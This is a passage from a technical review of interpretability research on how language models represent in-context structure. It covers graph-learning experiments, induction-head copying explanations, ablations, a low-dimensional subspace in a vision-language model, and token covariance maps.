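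An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, describes a similar attribution method that divides a head's score among pairs of features in the query and key tokens. The method can consider many features at once without a separate contrast for each, but it needs an existing set of features and cannot find a direction missing from that set.

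## Language models that learn a graph from the prompt

In the binding experiments, high-variance directions encoded a box's position in a list that existed only in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) gave language models a graph to learn from the prompt. As the prompt grew, the hidden states, plotted along their leading principal components, came to form the shape of that graph. However, a simple averaging step can produce the same shape, and researchers disagree about whether the model uses that shape to answer.

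### Tracing a graph

Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk steps from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and the prompt is the list of words it visits. The model, usually Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, must predict a word that could come next. Accuracy is the total probability it gives to neighbours of the current word. Giving all 16 words equal probability would score 0.19 on average. Other prompts used a hexagonal grid of 30 words or a ring of ten. The ring prompts listed random pairs of neighbours instead of following a walk.

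They averaged each word's activations over the last 50 positions and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The points form no pattern when the prompt is short, but with long prompts, the first two components in the later layers arrange the words in the shape of the grid or ring. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" are still close together in layer 6, as expected from their similar meanings, but by layer 26 they are on opposite sides, matching their positions in the graph.

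The averaging removes all variation between occurrences of the same word, so a leading component of the averages might not be a leading eigenvector of the full hidden-state covariance.

Even with the averages, the leading components do not always show the graph. Park and colleagues also arranged the seven days of the week in a shuffled ring. The first two components kept the ordinary weekly order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new ring, so ranking directions by variance would have put the weekly order ahead of the structure that matched the predictions. The experiment did not remove either pair of components, so it does not show which pair the predictions depended on.

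### The energy of a graph

To measure how well the activations fit a graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It is zero if all words have the same activation, so a low value is meaningful only if the words remain distinct.

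Park and colleagues prove that if the activations minimise this energy while keeping a minimum spread in several directions, their principal components are the non-constant patterns that change least between neighbours on the graph. In Llama, the first two components had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with the predicted patterns for the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 for the ring, and 0.75 and 0.76 for the hexagonal grid.

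The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the graph's structure first and then uses it to predict. They suggested that the model internally performs something like energy minimisation.

### Why a ring appears so easily

A ring of n words has patterns called modes. Mode k assigns word j the value cos(2πkj/n), or the sine of the same angle, so it completes k waves around the ring. Averaging the values of a word's two neighbours gives

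½[cos(2πk(j − 1)/n) + cos(2πk(j + 1)/n)] = cos(2πk/n) cos(2πkj/n).

The neighbour average therefore multiplies mode k by cos(2πk/n). For n = 10, it multiplies the first mode by 0.81 and the second by 0.31. Averaging alone would not give a circle, because it multiplies mode 5, which alternates between odd and even words, by −1, leaving it at full strength. But the residual stream also keeps each word's own vector, and adding this to the neighbour average changes the factor to 1 + cos(2πk/n).

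The last column below assumes that the ten words start with random vectors in a space with many dimensions.

| Mode k | Factor, neighbour average | Factor, own vector plus neighbour average | Share of variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 59.5% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 31.2% |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.69 | 8.7% |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.19 | 0.7% |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0% |

Before this step, mode 1 has 22 per cent of the variance, the same as modes 2, 3 and 4. Afterwards it has more than all the other modes combined, so its cosine and sine become the first two principal components. They place word j at an angle of 2πj/10, which puts the words in order around a circle. The step also cuts the energy, relative to the total variance, by 59 per cent. Adding some of its neighbours' vectors to each word's vector is enough to produce both the circle and the fall in energy, so neither is evidence that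 the model has learned the shape of the ring.

In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) prove a more general result for many layers. They assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four kinds: to earlier copies of the same word, to its neighbours, to all words, and to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, these four kinds accounted for over 70 per cent of attention connections. Under this assumption, the smoothest patterns on the graph dominate the word vectors in the limit of long prompts and many layers, provided the layers' other operations do not disturb them too much.

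Yang and colleagues conclude that falling energy results from this smoothing and does not drive it. Their measurements fit this view, because minimising energy would have lowered both the total energy and the energy in the smoothest patterns. Instead, the total fell from layer to layer while the energy in the smoothest patterns rose.

### Copying by induction heads

The model may be able to predict a valid next word by copying from the prompt, without a map of the graph. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied one such copying mechanism. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each position. An induction head then attends to positions whose preceding word matches the current word, and copies the word it finds there. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying always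 gives a valid answer.

Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy did not follow the curve for a model that answers perfectly after a word has appeared once or twice. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. This rules out instant copying, but a copying circuit that needs more repetitions could still produce such a curve.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026, ICLR Blogposts) tested the copying explanation on the four-by-four grid. Arditi scored all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on a separate text of repeated random tokens, then zeroed the outputs of the highest-scoring ones. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) repeated part of this work and also removed the directions in which the grid appears.

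| Removed from the model | Accuracy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.90 | Both |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Arditi |
| 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Arditi |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Arditi |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Arditi |
| Three directions that draw the grid | 0.70 | Ransome |
| Three random directions | 0.90 | Ransome |

Removing the 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half but left the grid visible in the first two components, so the grid alone is not enough to produce good answers. Removing the 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy and also destroyed the grid, which fits the idea that these heads mix neighbours together. Arditi also showed that one mixing step turns 16 random vectors into a clear grid. In Llama itself, the activation for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

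He concludes that the picture is a by-product of copying. But he also points out that previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, whereas the grid appears only after many words. Larger samples cannot explain the delay, because Park and colleagues averaged over 50 positions regardless of the prompt's length. The theory of Yang and colleagues, in which each word's vector stabilizes as the prompt grows, may partly explain it.

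### Changing the directions that draw the graph

Ransome's ablation challenges the idea that the picture is only a by-product. He found the first two components in each of ten runs with the same words in the same places, combined them into three directions, and removed these from the residual stream. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, whereas removing three random directions left it at 89.7. The random control is weak because it did not remove the same amount of variance, but the result is still evidence that the predictions depend on the high-variance directions.

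In Ransome's replication, removing the 32 strongest copying heads cut accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the three directions as well cut it to 20 per cent, close to chance. He infers that these heads contribute partly through the directions.

The same tests show that the weights do not store these directions. When Ransome kept the words but shuffled their places on the grid, the two-dimensional subspace in which the grid appeared changed almost completely. Neighbour mixing predicts this change, because the directions depend on which words' vectors are added together. A search for one fixed eigenvector that matches the weights would miss this structure, as it would in the denoising model with a new subspace for every prompt.

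Park and colleagues had instead changed the first two components of the current word's activation to match another word's average, and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. It was a neighbour in 61 per cent of cases on the ring and 57 per cent on the grid, compared with 16 to 20 per cent with no change or a random one. Changing a third component as well raised the figures to 77 and 68 per cent.

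These results support the claim that the output depends on the leading components, but do not show whether the model uses them as coordinates on a map. The components also help identify the current word, which an induction head uses to find what followed that word earlier. Moving "apple" to the place of "car" could therefore simply make the head look for what followed "car".

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to Llama's activations for a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder. Moving an activation along the surface changed the model's predictions along one dimension of the graph without changing them along the other. Moving it in a straight line made the predictions jump between distant parts of the graph. For these graphs, position on the surface predicts the model's behaviour better than distance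 along any one direction.

### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for a case where copying and learning a global structure would have different effects. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between 100-word stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When the two graphs contributed equally, plots of the word averages showed the grid and the ring in separate, perpendicular subspaces. They argue that local copying would have blended the two into one representation.

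Principal components are perpendicular by construction, so finding the two graphs in perpendicular components is not informative. Blending each word's vector with those of its neighbours can also keep two graphs apart. Suppose 16 words form one ring in steps of one and a second ring in steps of three, and each word's vector gains the average of its neighbours in both. The ring calculation then multiplies mode k by 1 + ½[cos(2πk/16) + cos(6πk/16)]. The largest factors are 1.65 for mode 1, which corresponds to the first ring, and 1.27 for mode 5, which corresponds to the second. One round of blending therefore puts the first ring in the first pair of components and the second ring in the second pair.

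The other descriptive evidence is also mixed. For the ring, the paper's normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew, although lower values should mean a better fit. The model also needed more context to learn the grid than the ring, which the paper attributes to a preference for simpler structures. But the grid has 24 edges and the ring 16, so a copying circuit would also need more context for the grid.

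The interventions are stronger evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from each graph, and both ended in the same word. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced its activation at the final position with the activation from the other, a method called activation patching. They then measured how far the prediction moved from one graph's neighbours towards the other's, where 0 means no change and 1 a complete switch. The score was 0.60 after layer 16, 0.86 after layer 26 and 0.99 after layer 30.

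Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so by layer 30 the final activation largely contains the answer. Replacing it would switch the prediction whether the model had copied earlier transitions or used a map of the graph. Patching also raised the scores of neighbours whose links never appeared in the prompt being altered. The paper presents this as evidence against simple replay of earlier transitions, but the links could have appeared in the prompt that supplied the activation, where a copying circuit would have copied them.

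Steering is more specific because it uses one direction for all prompts. The experimenters subtracted the average activation in 1,000 ring prompts from the average in 1,000 grid prompts and added multiples of the difference to the activations in new ring prompts.

| Multiple added | Grid minus ring | Random direction, same length | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
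| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The random control shows that the size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect. The shuffled control repeats the calculation after mixing up which prompts came from which graph, and it shows that subtracting any two averages isn't enough either. The output therefore responds to a direction that separates the two graphs. But adding the actual difference once moves the prediction less than a tenth of the way, and the large effect requires adding five times that difference. The paper did not compare this direction with the leading eigenvectors, so the result is evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction has high variance.

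### Transitions that never appeared

A better way to test for copying is to test the model on pairs that the prompt leaves out. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Their prompts follow a walk on a hidden four-by-four grid in which each place stands for four words of similar meaning. At each step, the prompt shows one of the place's four words at random. They withheld the transitions between certain pairs of words and later tested the model on them.

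After a long prompt, the model favoured words from neighbouring places even for transitions it had not seen, though less strongly than for those it had. Copying exact pairs cannot produce this, but a looser form of copying could, because the words at each place are similar in meaning. If "rain" was followed by an animal, an attention head that treats "snow" much like "rain" would also predict an animal after "snow".

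Long prompts also made activations over short stretches of the walk vary more along a single leading direction. Successive activations followed a straighter path, and the straightening increased with the model's preference for valid neighbours. In question-and-answer tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the path through the answer did not straighten consistently as the number of examples grew. Hosseini and colleagues made no interventions, so the link between geometry and performance is a correlation, even on the grids.

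### Failures to use the graph

A model that has learned a map of the graph should be able to use it for more than predicting the next step of a walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026), using three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They first confirmed that the distances between the words' average representations came to match the distances between the words on the graph.

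One experiment put the walk either in the model's own reply, which the model continued, or in the user's message, so that the model had to start a reply before giving the next word. The hidden states matched the graph about equally well in both conditions. The models reliably gave a valid word when continuing the walk but struggled when starting a reply, and longer prompts did not help. The copying account predicts this failure because markers separate the walk from the reply, so the current token is no longer a word from the graph and an induction head has no graph word to match.

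In a harder task, the prompt contained the walk and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two places below it. These two words never appear side by side in the walk, so copying a neighbour cannot give the answer. Accuracy was about 40 per cent on the four-by-four grid and generally poor elsewhere. Accuracy on that grid was also about 40 per cent for a rule that moves only one place, but choosing a neighbour at random would score 33 per cent.

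Some models exceeded 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues describe the learned representations as largely "inert". Their measurements also suggest that the graph structure had partly faded where the model had to use it, because the activations of the same words fitted the graph less well within the examples of the rule than during the walk.

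Four reasoning models from 2025, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, did better on lines but still failed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Researchers could not inspect the reasoning models' hidden states, so it is unclear whether the models failed to learn the graph or failed to use it.

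## Compression to a few directions in large pretrained models

When language models learned a grid from the prompt, the directions in which the grid appeared changed with the arrangement of the words. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) instead found about ten directions that stay the same from prompt to prompt in a pretrained vision-language model. The model partly uses these directions to compare images when it classifies new ones from a few labelled examples. The paper also proposes a mechanism that links the directions to the principal components of the examples, which makes it the closest test of the leading-eigenvector idea in a model of practical size.

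### A learned projection

The main experiments use Ministral 3 (3B), whose text decoder has 26 layers and a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions. Each prompt shows nine labelled images, three from each of three classes, and then a tenth image to classify. The images come from one of ten datasets, which include satellite photographs, textures, flowers and aircraft. The labels are the invented words "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip", so the model has to learn from the examples what each label means. It gets 82.4 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

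The model predicts each label at the colon just before it. De Senneville and colleagues tested whether the activations at the colons group the images by class. They used a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the activations for each class and picks the class whose average has the largest dot product with the query's activation. This classifier was close to chance at the colons but did about as well as the model itself on the averaged image tokens. Either the information about the image never reached the colon, or it occupied a small part of the activation space there.

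They then froze the model and trained a matrix Φ for each layer, which projects the 3,072 dimensions down to 128. If z is the projected query and μₖ the average of the projected examples in class k, the training loss is

Σₖ (z·μₖ − tₖ)²,

where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The colon comes before its own image's label, so its activation cannot contain that label. After this projection, the classifier's accuracy at the colons peaked at layer 16 at around 90 per cent, higher than the model's own.

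Φ has 128 output dimensions, but its effective dimension is much lower. The paper measures this by the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ. This ratio is n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. At layer 16, the ratio for Φ was 10.2, compared with an average of about 90 for the matrices in the model's attention heads. In four other models, from the Ministral and Qwen families, it was between 7.5 and 10.3.

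The exact number of dimensions depends on the training data. For the image tokens at layer 15, training on all ten datasets gave 9.7 dimensions and training on aircraft alone gave 6.6. With four classes and four examples of each (17 images per prompt), the number rose only to about 11, so it isn't simply the number of images. The training procedure doesn't force a low number, because it gave 32 dimensions for the image tokens that enter the decoder.

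### Removing the subspace

De Senneville and colleagues tested whether the model uses this subspace by removing or doubling parts of it at layer 16. They ordered the subspace's directions by the singular values of Φ.

| Change at layer 16, three examples per class | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove 128 random dimensions | −1.9 |
| Remove the leading 15 dimensions | −12.9 |
| Remove all 128 dimensions | −11.4 |
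| Remove dimensions 16 to 128 | +1.6 |
| Double the leading 15 dimensions | +3.9 |
| Remove the leading 15 at the colons only | −0.9 |

The random control is weak because it removes only about 4 per cent of an activation's squared length on average, and the learned subspace may hold much more. The doubling experiment helps address this weakness, because simply damaging the model would be unlikely to improve its accuracy. The leading 15 dimensions therefore carry information that the model uses.

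The model also has other ways to classify the images, since it still gets 69.5 per cent right without the 15 dimensions and loses only about a quarter of its advantage over chance. Removing the dimensions only at the colons has a small effect, perhaps because later layers copy the same information back from other text tokens, as the paper suggests.

Many later heads depend on the subspace. One can treat a head as a classifier that predicts the class whose examples the query attends to most. Of the heads after layer 16, 14.8 per cent were more than 80 per cent accurate, and removing the subspace cut this share to 1.4 per cent. Among induction heads, which copy the labels of similar examples, the share fell from 23.3 to 1.4 per cent.

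### Compression before the labels matter

The compression happens mostly in the image tokens, where the effective dimension falls from 32 at the input to about 10 at layer 15. Classification using the leading ten dimensions makes 29 per cent fewer errors at layer 15 than at the input, although classification using the full space is no more accurate at layer 15. Attention then carries the result to the text tokens. Blocking attention from image tokens to text tokens between layers 15 and 16 lowers accuracy by 5.2 points, and removing the image subspace at layer 15 lowers it by 6.4.

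Randomly assigning the labels barely affected how well the subspace separated the classes as it formed, or its peak accuracy. Correct labels helped only in later layers. The early layers therefore do not use the labels to choose which visual differences to keep, so the labels cannot explain the small number of dimensions. Similarities between the images remain a possible cause.

### How attention could do it

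The nearest-centroid classifier needs only the dot products between images. Ten images span at most ten dimensions, so ten-dimensional vectors can always reproduce their dot products exactly. De Senneville and colleagues show that linear attention layers can find such vectors.

Give each image i a fixed high-dimensional vector xᵢ and a short vector zᵢ that the layers can change. The zᵢ occupy the same coordinates of the residual stream in every prompt. A head can score a pair of images by xᵢ·xⱼ − zᵢ·zⱼ, using a key-query matrix that is the identity on the x coordinates and minus the identity on the z coordinates. If its value for image i is ηzᵢ, where η is a step size, each layer makes the update

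zⱼ ← zⱼ + η Σᵢ zᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ − zᵢ·zⱼ).

When two images are more alike in their x vectors than in their z vectors, the update pulls their z vectors together, and in the opposite case it pushes them apart. With the vectors as columns of matrices X and Z, the update becomes

Z ← Z − ηZ(ZᵀZ − XᵀX),

and Z(ZᵀZ − XᵀX) is the gradient of ¼‖ZᵀZ − XᵀX‖². Each layer therefore takes one step of gradient descent towards matching all the dot products.

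At the minimum, Z = QUᵀX, where the columns of U are the principal directions of the images in this prompt (without subtracting their mean) and Q has perpendicular columns of length 1. So the z vectors contain the images' principal component coordinates, up to a rotation. The proof requires at least as many z coordinates as images, linearly independent starting vectors and a small enough step size η. Under these conditions, the squared error eventually shrinks by a factor of about exp(−4ηλ) per layer, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX.

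### Changing eigenvectors in a fixed subspace

In this construction, the model can use the same directions even when the examples vary in different ones. Suppose one prompt contains the images (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and another contains (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The two prompts have perpendicular principal directions, but the dot products among their images are the same. If the z vectors start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), they end as (3, 0) and (0, 1) in both prompts. A later head can therefore use the same key and query weights to compare the images in either prompt.

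The weights store which coordinates to write to but none of the examples' eigenvectors, unlike the attention head of Maulen-Soto and Boyer, which stored a leading eigenvector in its weights. This transformer matches dot products without isolating any eigenvector, whereas the one He and colleagues constructed outputs eigenvectors one after another. Even the z coordinates have no fixed link to particular components, because the rotation Q depends on the starting vectors.

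With enough coordinates, the construction keeps every component of the examples, even those with little variance. Variance determines which components are kept only when coordinates or layers are limited. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient descent in matrix factorization*, studied the same update in transposed form and showed that gradient descent learns the components with larger eigenvalues first, and that with r coordinates the best solution keeps only the r leading ones. For r = 1, *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) gives the minima as the two scaled copies of the leading eigenvector.

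Limiting the number of layers has a similar effect. Suppose XᵀX has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the step size is 1/72, which the convergence proof allows near the solution. Each layer then removes 25 per cent of the remaining error in the first component but less than 3 per cent in the second. After 16 layers, 1 per cent of the error in the first component remains, compared with 64 per cent in the second.

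The paper's simulation avoids this difficulty. It compresses nine random vectors from 1,024 dimensions to 32. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the eigenvalues are nearly equal. The error became negligible within 16 layers, even in separate runs with softmax and with a causal mask, which stops each image from using later ones. The softmax run also required centred vectors and rescaled values. Real images of the same class resemble each other, so their eigenvalues would be much less equal and the weaker components would take longer to match.

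### The heads that fit the construction

De Senneville and colleagues looked for this mechanism in Ministral by scoring each head on how well its value and output weights map the image subspace of one layer into that of the next. In the construction, this match is perfect. The top 2 per cent of heads, about 17 of 832, were concentrated before layer 15, in layers where attention between images was also high, although the scores did not use attention.

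They then blocked these heads' attention from image tokens to the tokens of other images and retrained the projection, using an equal number of random heads as a control. Blocking the selected heads eliminated the gain in accuracy within ten dimensions. This is causal evidence that the compression relies on comparing images and that a few heads are responsible for much of it.

The selection does not test whether the heads' attention scores include the subtraction that distinguishes the construction from simpler kinds of mixing. Without the subtracted term zᵢ·zⱼ, each layer would multiply Z by I + ηXᵀX. This is a form of the power method, which strengthens the leading components at every layer instead of matching the dot products. The selected heads often attend to similar images, which is expected under either mechanism. De Senneville and colleagues do not claim to have found the exact circuit.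 They call non-causal attention their strongest assumption, since most vision-language models, including this one, process their prompts in order.

The connection to leading eigenvectors is also indirect because the subspace came from training on class labels, not from principal component analysis. The eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ measure how strongly the learned projection weights each direction, not how much the activations vary along it. The classifier's near-chance accuracy at the colons before projection suggests that larger components unrelated to class dominate the dot products there. The ten directions could therefore rank low in the hidden-state covariance and still affect the answer.

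### Tasks that the subspace helps or hurts

The projection learned from images also separated positive from negative film reviews at the colon, so the subspace is not specific to vision. Its effect on accuracy depends on the task. The next table shows the results on seven benchmarks, with two examples per class, when de Senneville and colleagues removed or doubled all 128 dimensions.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Removed | Doubled |
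|---|---|---|---|
| Name the class of an image | 84.0 | −11.0 | +11.5 |
| Is this image and request harmful? | 63.0 | −17.0 | +6.0 |
| Can the image answer this question? | 72.0 | −4.0 | +1.5 |
| Do two images match? | 81.0 | +6.5 | −4.0 |
| Does the caption fit? (SugarCrepe) | 57.5 | +5.5 | −3.0 |
| Is the claim about the image false? | 75.0 | +3.0 | −5.5 |
| Does the caption fit? (NaturalBench) | 61.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

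Removing the subspace hurt all three classification tasks and helped three of the four matching tasks. In a matching task, the answer depends on whether two parts of the query agree, and queries that look alike can have different answers. The paper attributes the result to the subspace biasing the model towards the answers of visually similar examples. Each benchmark had 200 test cases, so a change of three points is only six answers. However, removing and doubling the subspace had opposite effects on six of the seven tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The model can therefore use a direction as a feature even when doing so makes its answers worse.

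### Task subspaces in text models

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger subspace in Llama-3-8B. Each prompt gives 12 examples of a relation, such as country and capital, and then a new case. The subspace comes from the singular vectors of the cross-covariance between the activations and the correct targets. Like the contrasted covariances described earlier, this method favours variation linked to a chosen variable over variation in general. At layer 30, 73 directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space were enough to capture 98 per cent of the squared cross-covariance.

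Accuracy was 66 per cent on prompts with intact examples and 40 per cent on prompts with corrupted ones. Copying the 73 dimensions from an intact run into a corrupted one raised accuracy to 60.5 per cent, restoring 78.8 per cent of the difference. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions restored nothing. This is a more convincing control than copying a small random subspace, because copying 4,023 dimensions changes far more of the activation.

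But layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so the copied state may already contain the answer, as in the graph experiments that replaced activations this late. In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced the state in the subspace with the state from a prompt about a different relation. The model's answer followed the new relation in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of equal dimension. Copying the new answer would have the same effect as copying the new relation, so these experiments don't establish how the model represents the task before it finds the answer.

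*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examined ordinary principal components, using sequences generated by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer would update the probability of each hidden state after every symbol. A linear readout recovered most of the available information about these probabilities from the first 64 to 128 components of the model's activations. With only a few components, the readout did worst in the middle layers, and harder sequences required more components. Leading components can therefore contain what a model infers from its prompt, whether or not the model uses it.

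### Maps of covariance between tokens

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied how the covariance within a prompt changes from layer to layer. The study covers 14 language models and 12 benchmarks in which the model chooses among listed answers. If the rows of H are a prompt's T token activations, each with D coordinates, and H̃ is H after subtracting the average row, the token covariance map is

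C = H̃H̃ᵀ/D.

The entry in row i and column j of the map measures how similarly tokens i and j depart from the average. Like the matrix in the analysis of attention sinks, the map relates token positions rather than feature directions, so its eigenvectors cannot align with a head's key. An eigenvector might instead give large weights to every token in the second answer option. The map can still show how concentrated the variance is, because each eigenvector is paired with a direction in activation space.

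In all 14 models, the effective rank of the map fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose. Eliasof describes this as compression followed by comparison. In the later layers, the map showed more covariance between the options and the question, or among the options, depending on the benchmark. An early readout of the answer was also most accurate well after the minimum. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came about 11 per cent of the way through the layers and the most accurate readout came at 74 per cent.

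The later structure depends on the options, but not clearly on whether the model is asked to choose between them. Replacing the options with placeholders of similar length left the compression in place and weakened the later covariance. Instructing the model only to inspect the options left the compressed layers almost the same and did not reliably change the later structure. "Comparison" is therefore an interpretation of the map, because the covariance alone doesn't show that the model is comparing anything.

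### One very large activation

The compression may have a simpler cause, the kind of huge first-token activation described earlier. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced low-rank middle layers to such an activation in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. When they stopped the first layer's MLP from writing to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the strong compression and the attention sinks both disappeared.

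This account fits several findings about token covariance maps. In Pythia-410M, which both papers studied, the large activation appears at layer 5 whatever the input, and it develops early in training. Eliasof found that rewording the prompt or changing the options left the layer of minimum rank unchanged, and that the minimum was absent before training. At that layer, MLPs lowered the effective rank and attention raised it, which is also consistent with an MLP writing one very large vector.

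Centring the activations does not remove the effect. If the first token's activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 others, the average activation is about ten times as long as each of those others, so subtracting it leaves all 99 pointing in nearly the same direction. Scaling every token to equal length after centring, as Eliasof did in one control, would still give a map of very low rank. Removing the first token before centring and then recomputing the maps would better test whether the prompt's content is also compressed.

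### Keeping only the leading patterns

Eliasof also intervened on the compressed layers, projecting their activations onto the leading eigenvectors of C and then running the rest of the model. These eigenvectors are patterns over tokens, but keeping the first r of them is equivalent to keeping the first r principal components of that prompt's centred activations. The test therefore bears on whether the leading directions are sufficient for the answer.

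Applying the projection to the original activations removes the weaker components and, as a side effect, subtracts the average activation from every token. This happens because C is computed from centred activations, so its leading eigenvectors are perpendicular to the pattern that weights every token equally.

Truncating to a quarter of the patterns reduced accuracy by 7.2 points on average across two models and three benchmarks. It also reduced the ratio of covariance between options to covariance within options, measured in the final layer, by 0.12. Random projections scaled to make the same size of change reduced this ratio less. Gaussian noise of the same size reduced it slightly more, but noise and truncation had about equal effects when half the patterns were kept. Truncation reduced accuracy more than every control in only two of 12 settings.

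The damage was not specific to the layer of minimum rank either. The largest effect on the ratio occurred within one layer of that layer in only one of 12 settings, and the effects were often larger in later layers. The experiment shows that disturbing this region affects later processing, but it gives no reason to single out the leading patterns or the directions paired with them.

In another experiment, Eliasof replaced the activations of one answer option with those from a prompt that had a different option of the same length in that position, then scored the new option alongside the original ones. At the layer of minimum rank, the new option became the model's first choice in about 10 per cent of cases. Its score relative to the best original option, measured in average log-probability per token, rose by 3.5 more than when Eliasof inserted the activations of an unrelated option. These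 activations therefore influence the choice, but the experiment cannot show which directions matter because it replaced all of them at once.
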